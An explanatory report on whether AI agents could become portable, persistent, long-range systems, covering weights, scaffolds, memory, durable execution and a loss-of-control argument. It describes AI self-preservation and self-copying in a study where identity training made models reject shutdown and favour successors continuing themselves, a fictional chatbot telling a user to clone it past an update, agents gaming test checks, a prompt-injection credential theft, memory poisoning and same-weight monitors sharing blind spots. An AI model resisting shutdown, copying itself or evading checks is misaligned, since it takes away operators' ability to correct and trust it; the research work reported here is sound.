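# Could AI systems become persistent, long-range agents, and what would the risks be?

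## What do portable, persistent and long-range mean for an AI system?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program or booking a journey. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Early chatbots built on such models answered a message and stopped, whereas an agent's outputs lead to further actions. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, an output may now trigger a database query, edit code, schedule another agent or move a physical instrument.

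An agent's model and the notes it keeps are data that people can copy, so the agent need not end when a conversation closes or a machine breaks down. This raises the question of whether such a system could pursue an aim for months or years, even after the people responsible for it have stopped monitoring it, and what harm might follow. The question combines being easy to copy, running for a long time and aiming at distant outcomes, but an AI system can have one of these properties without the others.

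### The parts of an agent

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters representing the strength of the connections in a neural network. They strongly affect what output the model produces from a given input. The weights are stored in a file, and whoever holds the file can copy it. Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer has made them available for download.

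A model file does nothing until a computer runs it. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one stream of input, such as a conversation. Instances do not correspond one-to-one with machines in a data centre. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a service may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and another in California, while a single chip handles several conversations at once.

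An instance works from its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. The weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use, so any information specific to the current task has to be in that window. Some definitions of an instance include the window. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by a context window and its first user, which is roughly one chat session. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds the agent's memory and history to the definition, and treats a copied agent as a new instance that diverges from its parent over time.

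The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model. It places text in the context window, receives the model's proposed action, carries that action out with a tool and puts the result back into the window. It then calls the model again, repeating the cycle until the job is done or a limit stops it. The scaffold also manages external memory, the files or databases in which an agent keeps information between calls to the model. The model and scaffold together make the agent, and its performance depends on both. Zhu and Cai point to work on coding agents in which a redesigned set of commands changed what a model could accomplish, with no change to its weights.

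An AI agent's parts can be kept separate so that its work continues even if the program running it crashes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company did this in its hosted service for long-running agents built on its model, Claude. Anthropic's engineers first put everything in one container, a sealed-off computing environment, and lost the session when a container failed. They then split the system into a log of everything that has happened, a scaffold, and a separate space where the agent runs code. If the scaffold crashes now, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last recorded event.

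The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. The operator can be hard to identify when agents are so easily copied and shut down. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in other companies' agents to speed up the home internet connection. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must at a minimum tie every action by an AI to some human principal, much as banking rules tie transactions to identifiable customers. The people affected by an agent are a separate group, and they may never have agreed to its running.

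### Three properties that come apart

An AI system is portable if someone can move or copy it to other hardware and it works as before. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal and the brain's kind mortal, because a brain's knowledge dies with its tissue. A copy of an open-weight model on an unused hard drive is as portable as an AI system can be, but it does no work and pursues no goals because nobody runs it. An agent may also depend on a scaffold, notes and passwords stored elsewhere, so copying the weights isn't enough to copy the agent.

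An agent is persistent if its work, memory or permissions continue beyond one session. This takes very little intelligence. For example, a scheduled service that emails a dentist's patients the day before their appointments may run for ten years, with a database and standing permission to send mail. It is not long-range, because it only deals with the next day's appointments. If it can only run on one old machine that nobody knows how to replace, it is not portable either.

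An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future its choices are aimed. An agent has a goal, in this sense, if its choices tend to bring about some outcomes over others, whatever may or may not be going on inside it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A chess program may give up a piece to reach a better position many moves later. Once the game ends, it needs no record of the game, and its choices were not aimed at any outcome in the next one. An engineer could even build it into a purpose-made chip that nobody can copy as a file. Its goal horizon can span many moves but is still short when measured in hours. The worry about AI agents concerns outcomes months or years away in the world outside the game.

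Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile across several dimensions, including goal-directedness, planning across time and autonomy. Zhu and Cai similarly object that people use "more agentic" to describe a stronger model, a richer scaffold, a longer-lived task or access to a more consequential environment, although none of these implies the others. For example, a weak model can have sweeping permissions.

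### Six kinds of persistence

Persistence needs further division, because different things can last. Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds; their name for the first is interaction persistence.

| Kind | What lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The exchange so far | A chatbot's tenth answer takes account of the first question |
| Task | An unfinished job | A coding agent stops overnight and resumes in the morning |
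| Episodic memory | Records of past events and reflections on them | An assistant retrieves its notes on last month's complaint |
| Skills | Procedures learned from earlier tasks | An agent reuses a program it wrote for another job |
| Environment | The state of the world outside the agent's view | A deleted file stays deleted after the agent shuts down |
| Authority | Credentials or permission to act | An agent can still log in to an account after its errand is over |

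Research systems often have only one or two of these properties. In Generative Agents, an experiment that Zhu and Cai cite, twenty-five language-model agents lived in a lasting simulated town and planned their days using episodic memory, a stored record of what had happened to them. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, built up lasting skills by saving working code to reuse later. Neither experiment included standing permission to act outside the simulated world.

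Authority differs from the other items in this table because it determines which of an agent's actions take effect on other people's money, files or machines. Memory, for example, shapes what an agent is likely to do, but an agent with complete notes on a company's accounts still can't move any money without a login. With a login, it could move money even if it had no notes, though it may well make mistakes.

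The difference grows over time, because an operator grants permission under particular circumstances and the permission remains in effect after they change. Zhu and Cai describe a scheduled agent that repeatedly modifies live systems and may encounter new policies, expired assumptions, or people its actions did not previously affect. They conclude that such an agent needs explicit conditions for renewal, a way to revoke its access, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. An instruction in ordinary language supplies little of this. For example, "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit or end date and leaves unclear whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket.

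Anthropic's redesign separates an agent's record from its access to outside services. Originally, code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who slipped instructions into the material Claude was processing only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal those credentials, and could then use them to start new sessions and assign them work. The newer system keeps the event log in one place and the access tokens for outside services in a secure vault, which the agent can reach only through an intermediary program. An operator of such a system can cut off the agent's access and still keep the record of what it did.

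Lasting memory still carries risks. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts the changeable layers of a persistent agent by how easily people can inspect and reverse them. A self-description file, which states what sort of assistant the agent is, is easy to read and restore. Memory is harder to inspect because a reviewer can see what the agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Changes to the weights are the hardest to inspect and undo.

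### Three durations

Claims about how "long" an AI can work mix up three measurements, and the best-known of them has a misleading name.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI agent can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.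 METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The figure also depends heavily on the kind of task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reports Tamay Besiroglu's observation that the same analysis would have given chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Those programs could not have run a business unattended for a day. It is also unclear what very long horizons mean. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors asks whether a three-year horizon would mean standing in for a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or doing the whole project alone. METR's tasks cannot settle this because they involve no back-and-forth with a human.

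Elapsed time is the calendar time over which an agent is active, including pauses. Goal horizon is how far ahead its intended outcomes lie. One agent might check the price of a flight every morning for a year. Its elapsed time is a year, but each check would take a person a minute, and the agent aims only to find that day's price. Another might spend ten minutes drafting a pension plan that would take an adviser an afternoon, choosing among options by their results thirty years later. A third might finish a programmer's full day of work in an hour, aiming only for a program that passes its tests. Zhu and Cai agree with METR that a long time horizon does not show how long an operator can safely leave an agent alone.

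### The argument

With these terms, the worry about persistent agents becomes an argument in six steps.

1. People can copy an AI system's weights and stored notes and move them between machines.
2. An agent can therefore outlast any particular session, computer or product.
3. Agents are becoming able to complete work that takes people weeks or months.
4. Agents may come to hold goals whose outcomes lie months or years ahead.
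5. The people responsible for an agent cannot attend to it closely for that long.
6. So serious harm could build up before anyone notices.

The claims about copying, long work and human attention are empirical. Engineers can try copying an agent, evaluators can set long tasks, and researchers can study how supervisors behave over weeks. The second step is partly an inference. Copying lets an agent outlast its hardware, but only if a person or program keeps running it and paying for the computing.

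The claim about long-range goals is also empirical, but it is harder to test because it concerns what an agent tends to do as well as what it can do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also distinguishes capabilities from propensities, and describes the evidence on both as scattered and unevenly evaluated. The claim also depends on where an agent's goals come from. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, operators mostly set the goals and leave AI systems to form sub-goals and plans. Arbel and colleagues hold that today's agents already pursue goals of their own, which come from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls.

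The last step is a conclusion about what could happen. The most extreme outcome is what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Other failures are slower and less dramatic. Tallam is mainly concerned that an agent could make a series of small updates, each reasonable at the time, that add up to behaviour nobody authorised. This kind of harm does not require long-range goals. For example, a billing agent working from an out-of-date price list could overcharge customers for a year even if its only goal were to clear each day's invoices.

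## What changes when an AI can be moved and copied between machines?

Anyone who has an AI system's files can make a copy of the system, which is not possible with a person. The argument about persistent agents starts from this difference. Geoffrey Hinton, who received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, treats it as a main reason to expect digital intelligence to overtake human intelligence.

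### Hinton's contrast

A person learns through changes in the connections between neurons. Those connections would be useless in another brain, which has different neurons with different wiring. When the brain dies, its knowledge is lost, except for what the person taught or wrote down. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such computation mortal. He applies the term to brains and to a possible kind of low-power analogue computer that would learn to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. The settings it learned would be of little use to another machine of the same design.

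Digital weights, by contrast, can move between machines because of how engineers design processors. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) traces this difference to the instruction set, a fixed list of operations that every processor of a given type can carry out. Programmers write for this list rather than for an individual chip, so any processor that implements it can run the program, whatever its speed or size. The weights are data for such a program, so they work the same way on a second machine, apart from small differences in rounding.

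Hinton sees two advantages in this. In a June 2025 talk in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* series, he said that a digital network can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as its connection strengths, or weights, are stored somewhere. Copies of a model can also pool what they learn. Thousands of copies can each work through different data and produce a set of proposed changes to the weights. The training system averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one benefits from all of the data. People have to pass on what they know through language, which Hinton calls slow and painful. He estimates that digital systems are millions of times better at sharing information.

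Hinton told a conference in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). That is true of training, but much less so of models in use, whose weights normally stay fixed. If one instance works out why a customer's printer keeps failing, other instances can use that lesson only if somebody trains the model further on the record or puts the lesson in a file they can read. Using a file takes much less compute than further training, but each instance then has to find the right note and fit it into its context window.

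Portability also requires extra energy. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) reports that moving data between a computer's processor and its separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on those data. Ororbia and Friston would give up portability for hardware that computes inside its own memory. Hinton agrees that analogue machines could use very little power, but he says no known way of training them scales as well as backpropagation, the method used to train today's networks. AI systems are portable because engineers build them on general-purpose digital hardware, and a shift to low-power analogue chips could make some future systems much harder to copy.

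### Which limits of a body does copying remove?

A human agent can be in only one place and follow only one demanding train of thought at a time, gets tired, and eventually dies. Copying an AI removes some of these limits and changes others.

Location matters less for an AI that can be copied, because the same weights can run in two data centres at once, and if one floods, the copy in the other keeps running. Where an agent runs may still affect what it can reach, since some company networks accept connections only from inside the building.

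Copying could also help avoid fatigue. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Such an emulation would get tired and bored as people do. Shulman proposes saving its state when it is most productive, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Language models already work a little like this, since each new conversation starts from the same weights, without the clutter that a long session leaves in the context window.

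Copying also means that an agent has no natural lifespan and can last as long as someone keeps a good copy, maintains software that can read it and pays to run it. Companies retire old models for ordinary commercial reasons. Hinton's version of immortality depends on someone finding another machine that can run the same instructions.

Attention changes the least, because a single instance still works on one stream of input. A thousand instances can read a thousand contracts in the time one instance takes to read one, but none of them has read the whole set, and a person or another system has to divide the work and combine the summaries. Instances could easily split up METR's thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, but they could not easily split up a long negotiation, because each offer depends on the reply to the previous one.

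### Heavy models and light notes

The cost of moving an agent depends on which part of it has to move. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, which is one byte. The file is one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second needs

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second the same file takes 22 hours.

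Running the model is harder than storing it. The weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need six of them, and the text the system is working on needs memory too. A pocket-sized drive can hold the file, but an ordinary laptop can't run the model at a useful speed. Smaller models are much easier to move. One with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 gigabytes, transfers over the fast link in 24 seconds and fits on a single accelerator.

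The agent's ten million words of notes, about the length of a hundred long novels, take up 60 megabytes at six bytes a word, counting the space. That is nearly 17,000 times smaller than the model. Sending the notes takes a twentieth of a second over the fast link and about five seconds over the home connection.

An agent's history is therefore much easier to move than its model. The weights may be the same for every customer. After a year of work, one agent differs from another in its record of what it has tried, what it has promised and whom it has dealt with, and nearly all of that record can be in the 60 megabytes.

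The agent's history can also move without the model, because notes are mostly ordinary text that a different model can read. An operator could switch an agent to a competitor's model in an afternoon and leave its files, task list and accounts where they were. A thief could copy the notes and pay for access to any capable model, without having to steal the trillion weights that the developer was guarding. If the notes contained passwords, the thief would also get the agent's permissions.

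A new model given an old agent's history gets its information and unfinished tasks, but won't necessarily act on them in the same way. A note saying "Be careful with refunds for this client" might lead one model to check the receipts and another to refuse every request. Skills from the old model's training don't carry over unless somebody wrote them down as procedures or code.

### What is it that persists?

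Suppose an agent handles grant applications for a small charity. In June the charity switches to a different model. In September somebody deletes the agent's notes by mistake, and a new instance pieces together what it can from old emails. The applications go out on time throughout, so the project continues despite the change of weights in June and the break in memory in September. Whether the agent's character, meaning its stable ways of behaving, survived the June switch depends on how similar the two models were and on the instructions they received.

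People rarely face this puzzle, because a person's body, memory, character and projects usually stay together. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) compares AI systems to plants instead. Pando is a grove in Utah of around 47,000 aspen trunks. Each looks like an individual, and felling one leaves the others standing, but they are genetically identical and grow from one root system. If a gardener grafted a branch from a different aspen onto one of the trunks, it isn't obvious whether that branch would be part of Pando. Kulveit argues that the answer depends on why one is asking, and that the same holds for AI. Language models add a further complication, because the same underlying text predictor can produce many different characters.

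Philosophers disagree about whether anything persists even within one conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses Jonathan Birch's argument that the lasting companion is an illusion, because when a service spreads one conversation over several data centres, only a written record connects the steps. Similarly, a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the clinical notes does not become the previous doctor. Keeling and Street reply that the new doctor might well count as a continuation of the previous one if the two were exact duplicates with identical memories and dispositions, as two instances of one model are. They accept that this reply fails when a service sends some questions to a smaller model. But they also argue that the character exists in the exchange between the user and whichever models take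 part, so it can survive a change of model.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also emphasizes the record, arguing that users talk to virtual entities bound to threads of conversational memory rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which reliably keeps its items between visits even though no single machine has to hold it throughout.

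An operator who wants to stop an agent can leave much of this dispute unresolved, but needs to know which parts of the system could restart the work. Birch accepts that there is a written record, which is enough for one instance to resume a payment schedule that another began. If the operator deletes the weights but leaves the notes and a scheduled job in place, another model can pick up the project. Deleting the notes removes the record of that work, but any harmful tendency that came from training remains in every other instance of the model.

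It may be possible to copy an AI's character without copying its weights. Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write stories about AI individuality. In one, a chatbot tells a user who fears losing it to an update to save their conversations, run a script that asks the chatbot hundreds of questions about itself, and use the answers to train a freely available model. The story is fiction and isn't evidence that any deployed system has tried this. But developers routinely train models on examples of the behaviour they want, so one attached user could copy a character this way without access to the company's servers.

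### Does it matter what a model calls "I"?

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that how a model defines "I" can affect its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to use "I" for the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short questions and answers about identity, and filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement. They then gave the models hypothetical decisions and counted which options the models picked.

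| What "I" means | Rise in rejecting a change that would end it | Approves replacement by an identical deployment | Approves an extra copy of its own deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 47% | 15% |
| Weights | 45 points | 74% | 53% |
| Running instance | 52 points | 11% | 24% |
| Model family | 27 points | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | 8 points | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 84% | 45% |

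Versions trained to identify with their weights often rejected a plan to delete every copy of those weights. They mostly approved shutting down their own deployment if an identical one would take over, but approved in only 18% of their answers when the replacement was an unrelated model. The extra copy in the last column had no practical use, since other systems in the scenario already met the need.

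These results complicate simple tests of whether a model accepts being switched off. A model that identifies with something copyable may readily agree to the loss of one machine, and an evaluator could mistake that for willingness to be shut down. Such a model is also more likely to favour extra copies. Compared with models without the added training, versions that identified with a single running instance approved extra copies only somewhat more often, but rejected ending that instance far more often.

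Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor for an operator. In 96% of answers, the models without the added training chose a successor that would follow the operator. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

The models chose from a list of options in hypothetical scenarios, with no tools and nothing to copy, and the researchers trained each version only once. Kulveit had already warned that language models' behavior in artificial-sounding ethical dilemmas may reveal little about them. The study is good evidence that a few plain statements about identity can shift a model's stated choices, but weak evidence about what an agent with access to a server would do.

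### Copies that act as a group

Shulman's 2010 paper describes a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members are each willing to be deleted for the group's shared aims. He expects competition to favour such groups. If skilled emulations earn more than it costs to rent their hardware, their owners will make more copies of them until wages fall to the rental price. A small advantage in productivity then determines which emulations can afford to keep running. A group that freely deletes tired copies and failed experiments gets more work out of each chip, so it can outbid emulations that want to preserve themselves.

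The same procedure produces workers with known loyalties. An organisation could test one saved emulation at length, by staging situations and inspecting its software, and then make a million copies. It would replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed the copy's values. Shulman points out that a government could staff an army, a civil service and a police force this way, and use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to run a dictatorship that never loses power. Joint teams of copies from rival states could also police an arms treaty that neither side would otherwise trust.

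Shulman had to explain why emulated people would agree to their own deletion. He noted that in a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned the other way. Deletion is easier to arrange with language models, because instances end routinely and nobody has to persuade them. Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general in a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

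Restoring a copy to its saved state protects its values by erasing what it has learned since. A persistent agent that relies on a year of accumulated notes can't be reset every day and stay useful. Either the members of the group are short-lived and keep little, or they keep their history and may change with it. An organisation can compromise by passing forward only notes that somebody has checked, though the checking takes a lot of work.

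Copies might also act together without organising or exchanging messages. Kulveit argues that systems with similar training can expect similar behaviour from one another, and that this may be enough to coordinate them. He suggests trying to fence against yourself with a toothpick in each hand. It is hard to have a real fight because you know what each hand will do next. A similar problem arises in safety schemes that use one AI to check another when both run on the same weights. Even if the two don't coordinate, the checker is likely to share the agent's blind spots.

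### Objections

**Software still needs chips, electricity and an owner.** The word "immortal" tends to hide this. A thousand separate copies of the trillion-parameter model would need six thousand of the accelerators described above, although a single loaded copy can serve many conversations at once. Hinton himself said in 2023 that a superior digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to run the power stations. But a copyable agent can run on any suitable computer, whereas a person needs one particular body. Destroying the agent's machine stops it only if nobody is willing to pay for another. Tests of self-replication try to measure whether an agent could obtain machines without human help.

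**Developers guard the weights of their leading models, but this only partly limits copying.** Good security makes those models hard to steal, but it doesn't limit the copies that the developer itself runs, and other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Hinton called publishing weights "crazy" in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), chiefly because criminals can retrain a released model for their own purposes. Guarding the weights also doesn't protect an agent's notes. It still helps somewhat, because a thief who attached stolen notes to a weaker model would get a weaker agent.

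**Agency may need a body.** Theorists of embodied cognition hold that a mind depends on the body it acts through. Ororbia and Friston link intelligent behaviour to the effort to survive in surroundings that could destroy the system, and they suggest that general intelligence may need to be tied to hardware so that it ends when the hardware does. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that things can go well or badly for an organism because it has to maintain itself, whereas a language model's measure of success is set from outside. The paper allows that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, captures part of what is missing. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) classes persistent personal agents as taking part in language but lacking both a body and precariousness, meaning that their continued existence does not depend on how an encounter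 goes.

If these theorists are right, today's agents have no stake in continuing to exist, which would remove one reason to expect them to resist being switched off. Other harms would remain, since an agent that empties a bank account does the same damage whether or not anything is at stake for it. Not every version of the theory requires a biological body. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* accepts a simulated one, as long as the body's state really changes what the agent can perceive and do. Software could meet that condition and still be copyable, though the copy would presumably be a second individual with its own history from then on. Kleiner's argument for mortal computation is about consciousness, and an agent can act whether or not it is conscious.

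**Copies may diverge or come into conflict.** They probably will if they keep separate notes and work for different people. For example, a buyer and a seller could use agents with identical weights to negotiate against each other over a price. Divergence makes the copies less like one enormous agent spread over thousands of machines. It also makes them harder to supervise, because supervisors who inspect one copy in January learn little about what the others are doing by June.

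Hinton's lecture abstract suggests that digital intelligences should be less prone to war than people, since they are immortal and did not evolve. But in a lecture at Oxford, as Nathan Gardels reports it, he argued that competition between them would start a new process of evolution, in which the systems that seized the most resources would win. Which view is closer to the truth depends a good deal on whether the owners of rival systems make them compete for computing power, and on whether a system that gains computing power can use it to make more copies of itself.

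## How is an agent that outlasts one session built?

A new copy of a model contains no record of what other copies have done. For work to continue from one week to the next, engineers have to add software that records the work, restarts the model at the right time and gives it the useful parts of the record. Much of this software is older than language models. Banks and airlines have used logs, timers and databases for decades to keep long jobs running through crashes.

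### The loop

Most agents, from coding agents to personal assistants, run the same loop of model call, tool use and result, as Prakash (2026) points out in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*. On each turn the scaffold gives the model the goal, the operator's instructions, a list of tools and the results so far. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for one supplier's messages, the scaffold checks that the agent has permission before running it.

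The loop comes from ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions. It is now so standard that *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which sorted 1,547 papers on long tasks by subject, put only one under the loop itself.

An agent can choose one step at a time or write out a full plan first. Chen and colleagues cite a test on well-defined data tasks in which planning everything in advance and revising only when necessary was as accurate as reconsidering after every step, and used only a third to a half as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text). A written plan also helps a persistent agent because the next session can pick it up from a file.

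The loop also needs a rule for stopping, since agents sometimes declare a half-finished job done. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual state of the outside world with the goal, rather than asking the same model whether it succeeded. But the comparison has to cover the right thing. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a system that let coding agents submit a change only if they included a file pointing to passing tests. The agents supplied the files and the tests passed, but no test checked whether the web page loaded without crashing.

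### When the context window fills

The text grows with every turn of the loop. Suppose an agent takes in 6,000 words of emails and tool results a day. After 41 days, its history comes to 246,000 words, as much as two or three novels. Some current models could take in that much at once, but an agent that reread its whole history each morning for six weeks would process more than five million words. If it read a 1,000-word summary each morning instead, it would process 42,000.

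A bigger window only partly helps, because models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near its ends. The scaffold therefore usually has the model summarise the older text and continue with the summary in its place, which engineers call compaction.

Summaries can omit important details because nobody knows for certain which ones will matter later. A summary might record that a supplier will deliver two days late but leave out that the supplier wanted a reply by Friday. Chen and colleagues cite ACON, a compression method whose developers found that generic summaries lose details that later steps need. A summary can also omit an instruction from the operator.

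Other designs are more selective. Context-Folding keeps the current work in full and removes the detail of a subtask once the agent has finished it. Git Context Controller lets an agent save, branch and restore versions of its context, as programmers do with version-control software for their code. A scaffold can also show the model only a summary and keep the complete history in a file, where the agent or a person can look up what the summary left out.

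### Writing to external memory and reading it back

Anything the agent will need after the session ends must be stored outside the context window. MemGPT, which popularised this approach, treated the window like a computer's working memory and an external store like its disk, and moved text between the two. In practice, the scaffold gives the model tools to save and search notes, or it searches the store and inserts what it finds into the window before calling the model.

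The search needs some way of ranking notes. The scaffold behind the simulated townspeople in *Generative Agents* scored each memory by recency, importance and relevance. It also periodically had the model draw general conclusions from its observations and store those too. Commercial memory systems can draw on more than an agent's own notes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among its sources, and warns that the system does not retain every detail.

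Retrieval gets harder as the store grows. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions were added around the relevant ones, while the store was still far from full. On another benchmark, with many competing facts, seven memory systems averaged 27.9% accuracy and did worse as later messages revised earlier facts. Some researchers now build in deliberate forgetting so that old and low-value notes don't crowd out useful ones.

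A model may find the right note and still not follow it. Meiklejohn describes a cycle in which Claude saved a rule to disk, ignored it, shipped the bug the rule was meant to prevent, and saved the rule again. Memory can also hold things it shouldn't. Microsoft reports that one of its agents found a password or similar secret in a customer's code, repeated it in a written report, and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. The secret was then in two more places that no routine for changing passwords covered. An attacker could also plant a false note.

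### Context, store or weights?

An agent can keep information in its context window, in an external store or in the model's weights. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between how long information lasts and how faithfully the system preserves it.

| Place | Durability | Accuracy | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends or the scaffold trims the text | Exact wording, though the model may overlook the middle of a long text | Easy: an operator can read the text |
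| External store | Until somebody deletes it; survives a change of model | Exact as written, but a search can miss a note or return an outdated one | Each note is readable, but a large store takes a long time to check |
| Weights | Until further training changes them | Good for general skills, poor as a record of particular events | Hard: nobody can look up a fact in the numbers |

Most persistent agents rely mainly on an external store for memory. A company is unlikely to retrain a model to record one customer's delivery date, and a date recorded in the weights would be hard to correct. Weights are better suited to abilities that the agent uses everywhere, such as reading an invoice. MemPO, a system that Chen and colleagues discuss, trains a model to judge what is worth keeping, so the skill of note-taking is in the weights and the notes are stored outside them. Research on agent memory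 has also focused more on external stores, with Chen and colleagues counting 294 papers on them and 103 on managing the context window.

### Surviving a crash

Even with saved notes, an agent may not know which actions it completed before a failure. Prakash describes durable execution, in which the software running the agent records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning and uses the saved results instead of repeating recorded steps, until it reaches the point where it stopped. The software must also record the model's outputs, since the model may respond differently to the same text the second time.

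Durable execution cannot entirely eliminate the delay between taking an action and recording it. If a machine fails after a bank has made a payment but before the agent has saved the confirmation, the record will not show the payment, and a program that retries will pay twice. A program that never retries avoids this, but it will miss the payment if the machine fails before sending the request.

Engineers deal with this by attaching a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to the request. The bank recognises the reference on the second attempt and returns the first result without moving any more money. This works only if the outside service supports it. Ordinary email doesn't, so an agent that is unsure whether it sent a message has to check its sent folder.

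An agent that waits three weeks for goods may resume under a newer version of its scaffold, whose steps no longer match the record it saved before the wait. The operator then has to either keep the old version running until the job is finished or write a program that converts the record.

### Waking up

A stored timer or a rule that responds to an event can start an agent, so no model has to run while the agent waits. ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can run once, repeat on a schedule, respond to an event or watch for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. The examples in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) include an automation that prepares a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel the user wants to follow.

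Timers can waste effort, because on most days nothing has changed. Events are more efficient, but messages between systems may arrive late, twice or not at all. An operator can use both timers and events, with events for speed and a daily check to catch anything they missed.

Agents also have to wait for people. In Prakash's example, an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and then three weeks for delivery. The scaffold should save the approval request, end the session, and start a new one when the answer comes. Products differ in how long they keep a request open. In xAI's agent product, approval requests from work that started without the user expire after about ten minutes, while requests made in a chat the user is in stay open until answered. A short limit prevents someone from approving a stale request the next morning, but it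 also stops overnight work that needs a decision. Users can also choose "Always allow", which can save a rule that permits later actions of the same kind without asking again.

### Handing work to other agents

An agent can also give part of a job to another agent, which has its own context window and sends back a short report. A main agent looking for a new supplier might start five subagents, each of which reads one company's catalogue. The main agent then reads five paragraphs instead of five catalogues. Because the subagents work at the same time, reading the catalogues takes a fifth as long.

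A subagent's short report, like any summary, may leave out an important detail. Subagents can also duplicate each other's work. For example, two might email the same supplier with different questions unless the scaffold records which subagent has taken which task. The operator must also make sure that stopping the main agent stops its subagents, and that a subagent sent to read catalogues doesn't inherit permission to spend money.

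Chen and colleagues found more papers on coordinating several agents (338) than on helping agents recover from errors (245), though they suspect error recovery is the harder unsolved problem. They also cite a study of testing in 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications. Developers spent more than 70% of their testing effort on tools and workflows, which are the most predictable parts of these agents, and less than 5% on the model's planning.

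### Six weeks with a supplier

Suppose a furniture workshop orders 600 chair frames at £40 each, in three deliveries of 200, due on days 14, 28 and 42. An agent tracks the contract. It can use the workshop's email and stock records and pay this supplier up to £8,000 at a time. A timer starts the agent at nine each morning, and it runs for five minutes.

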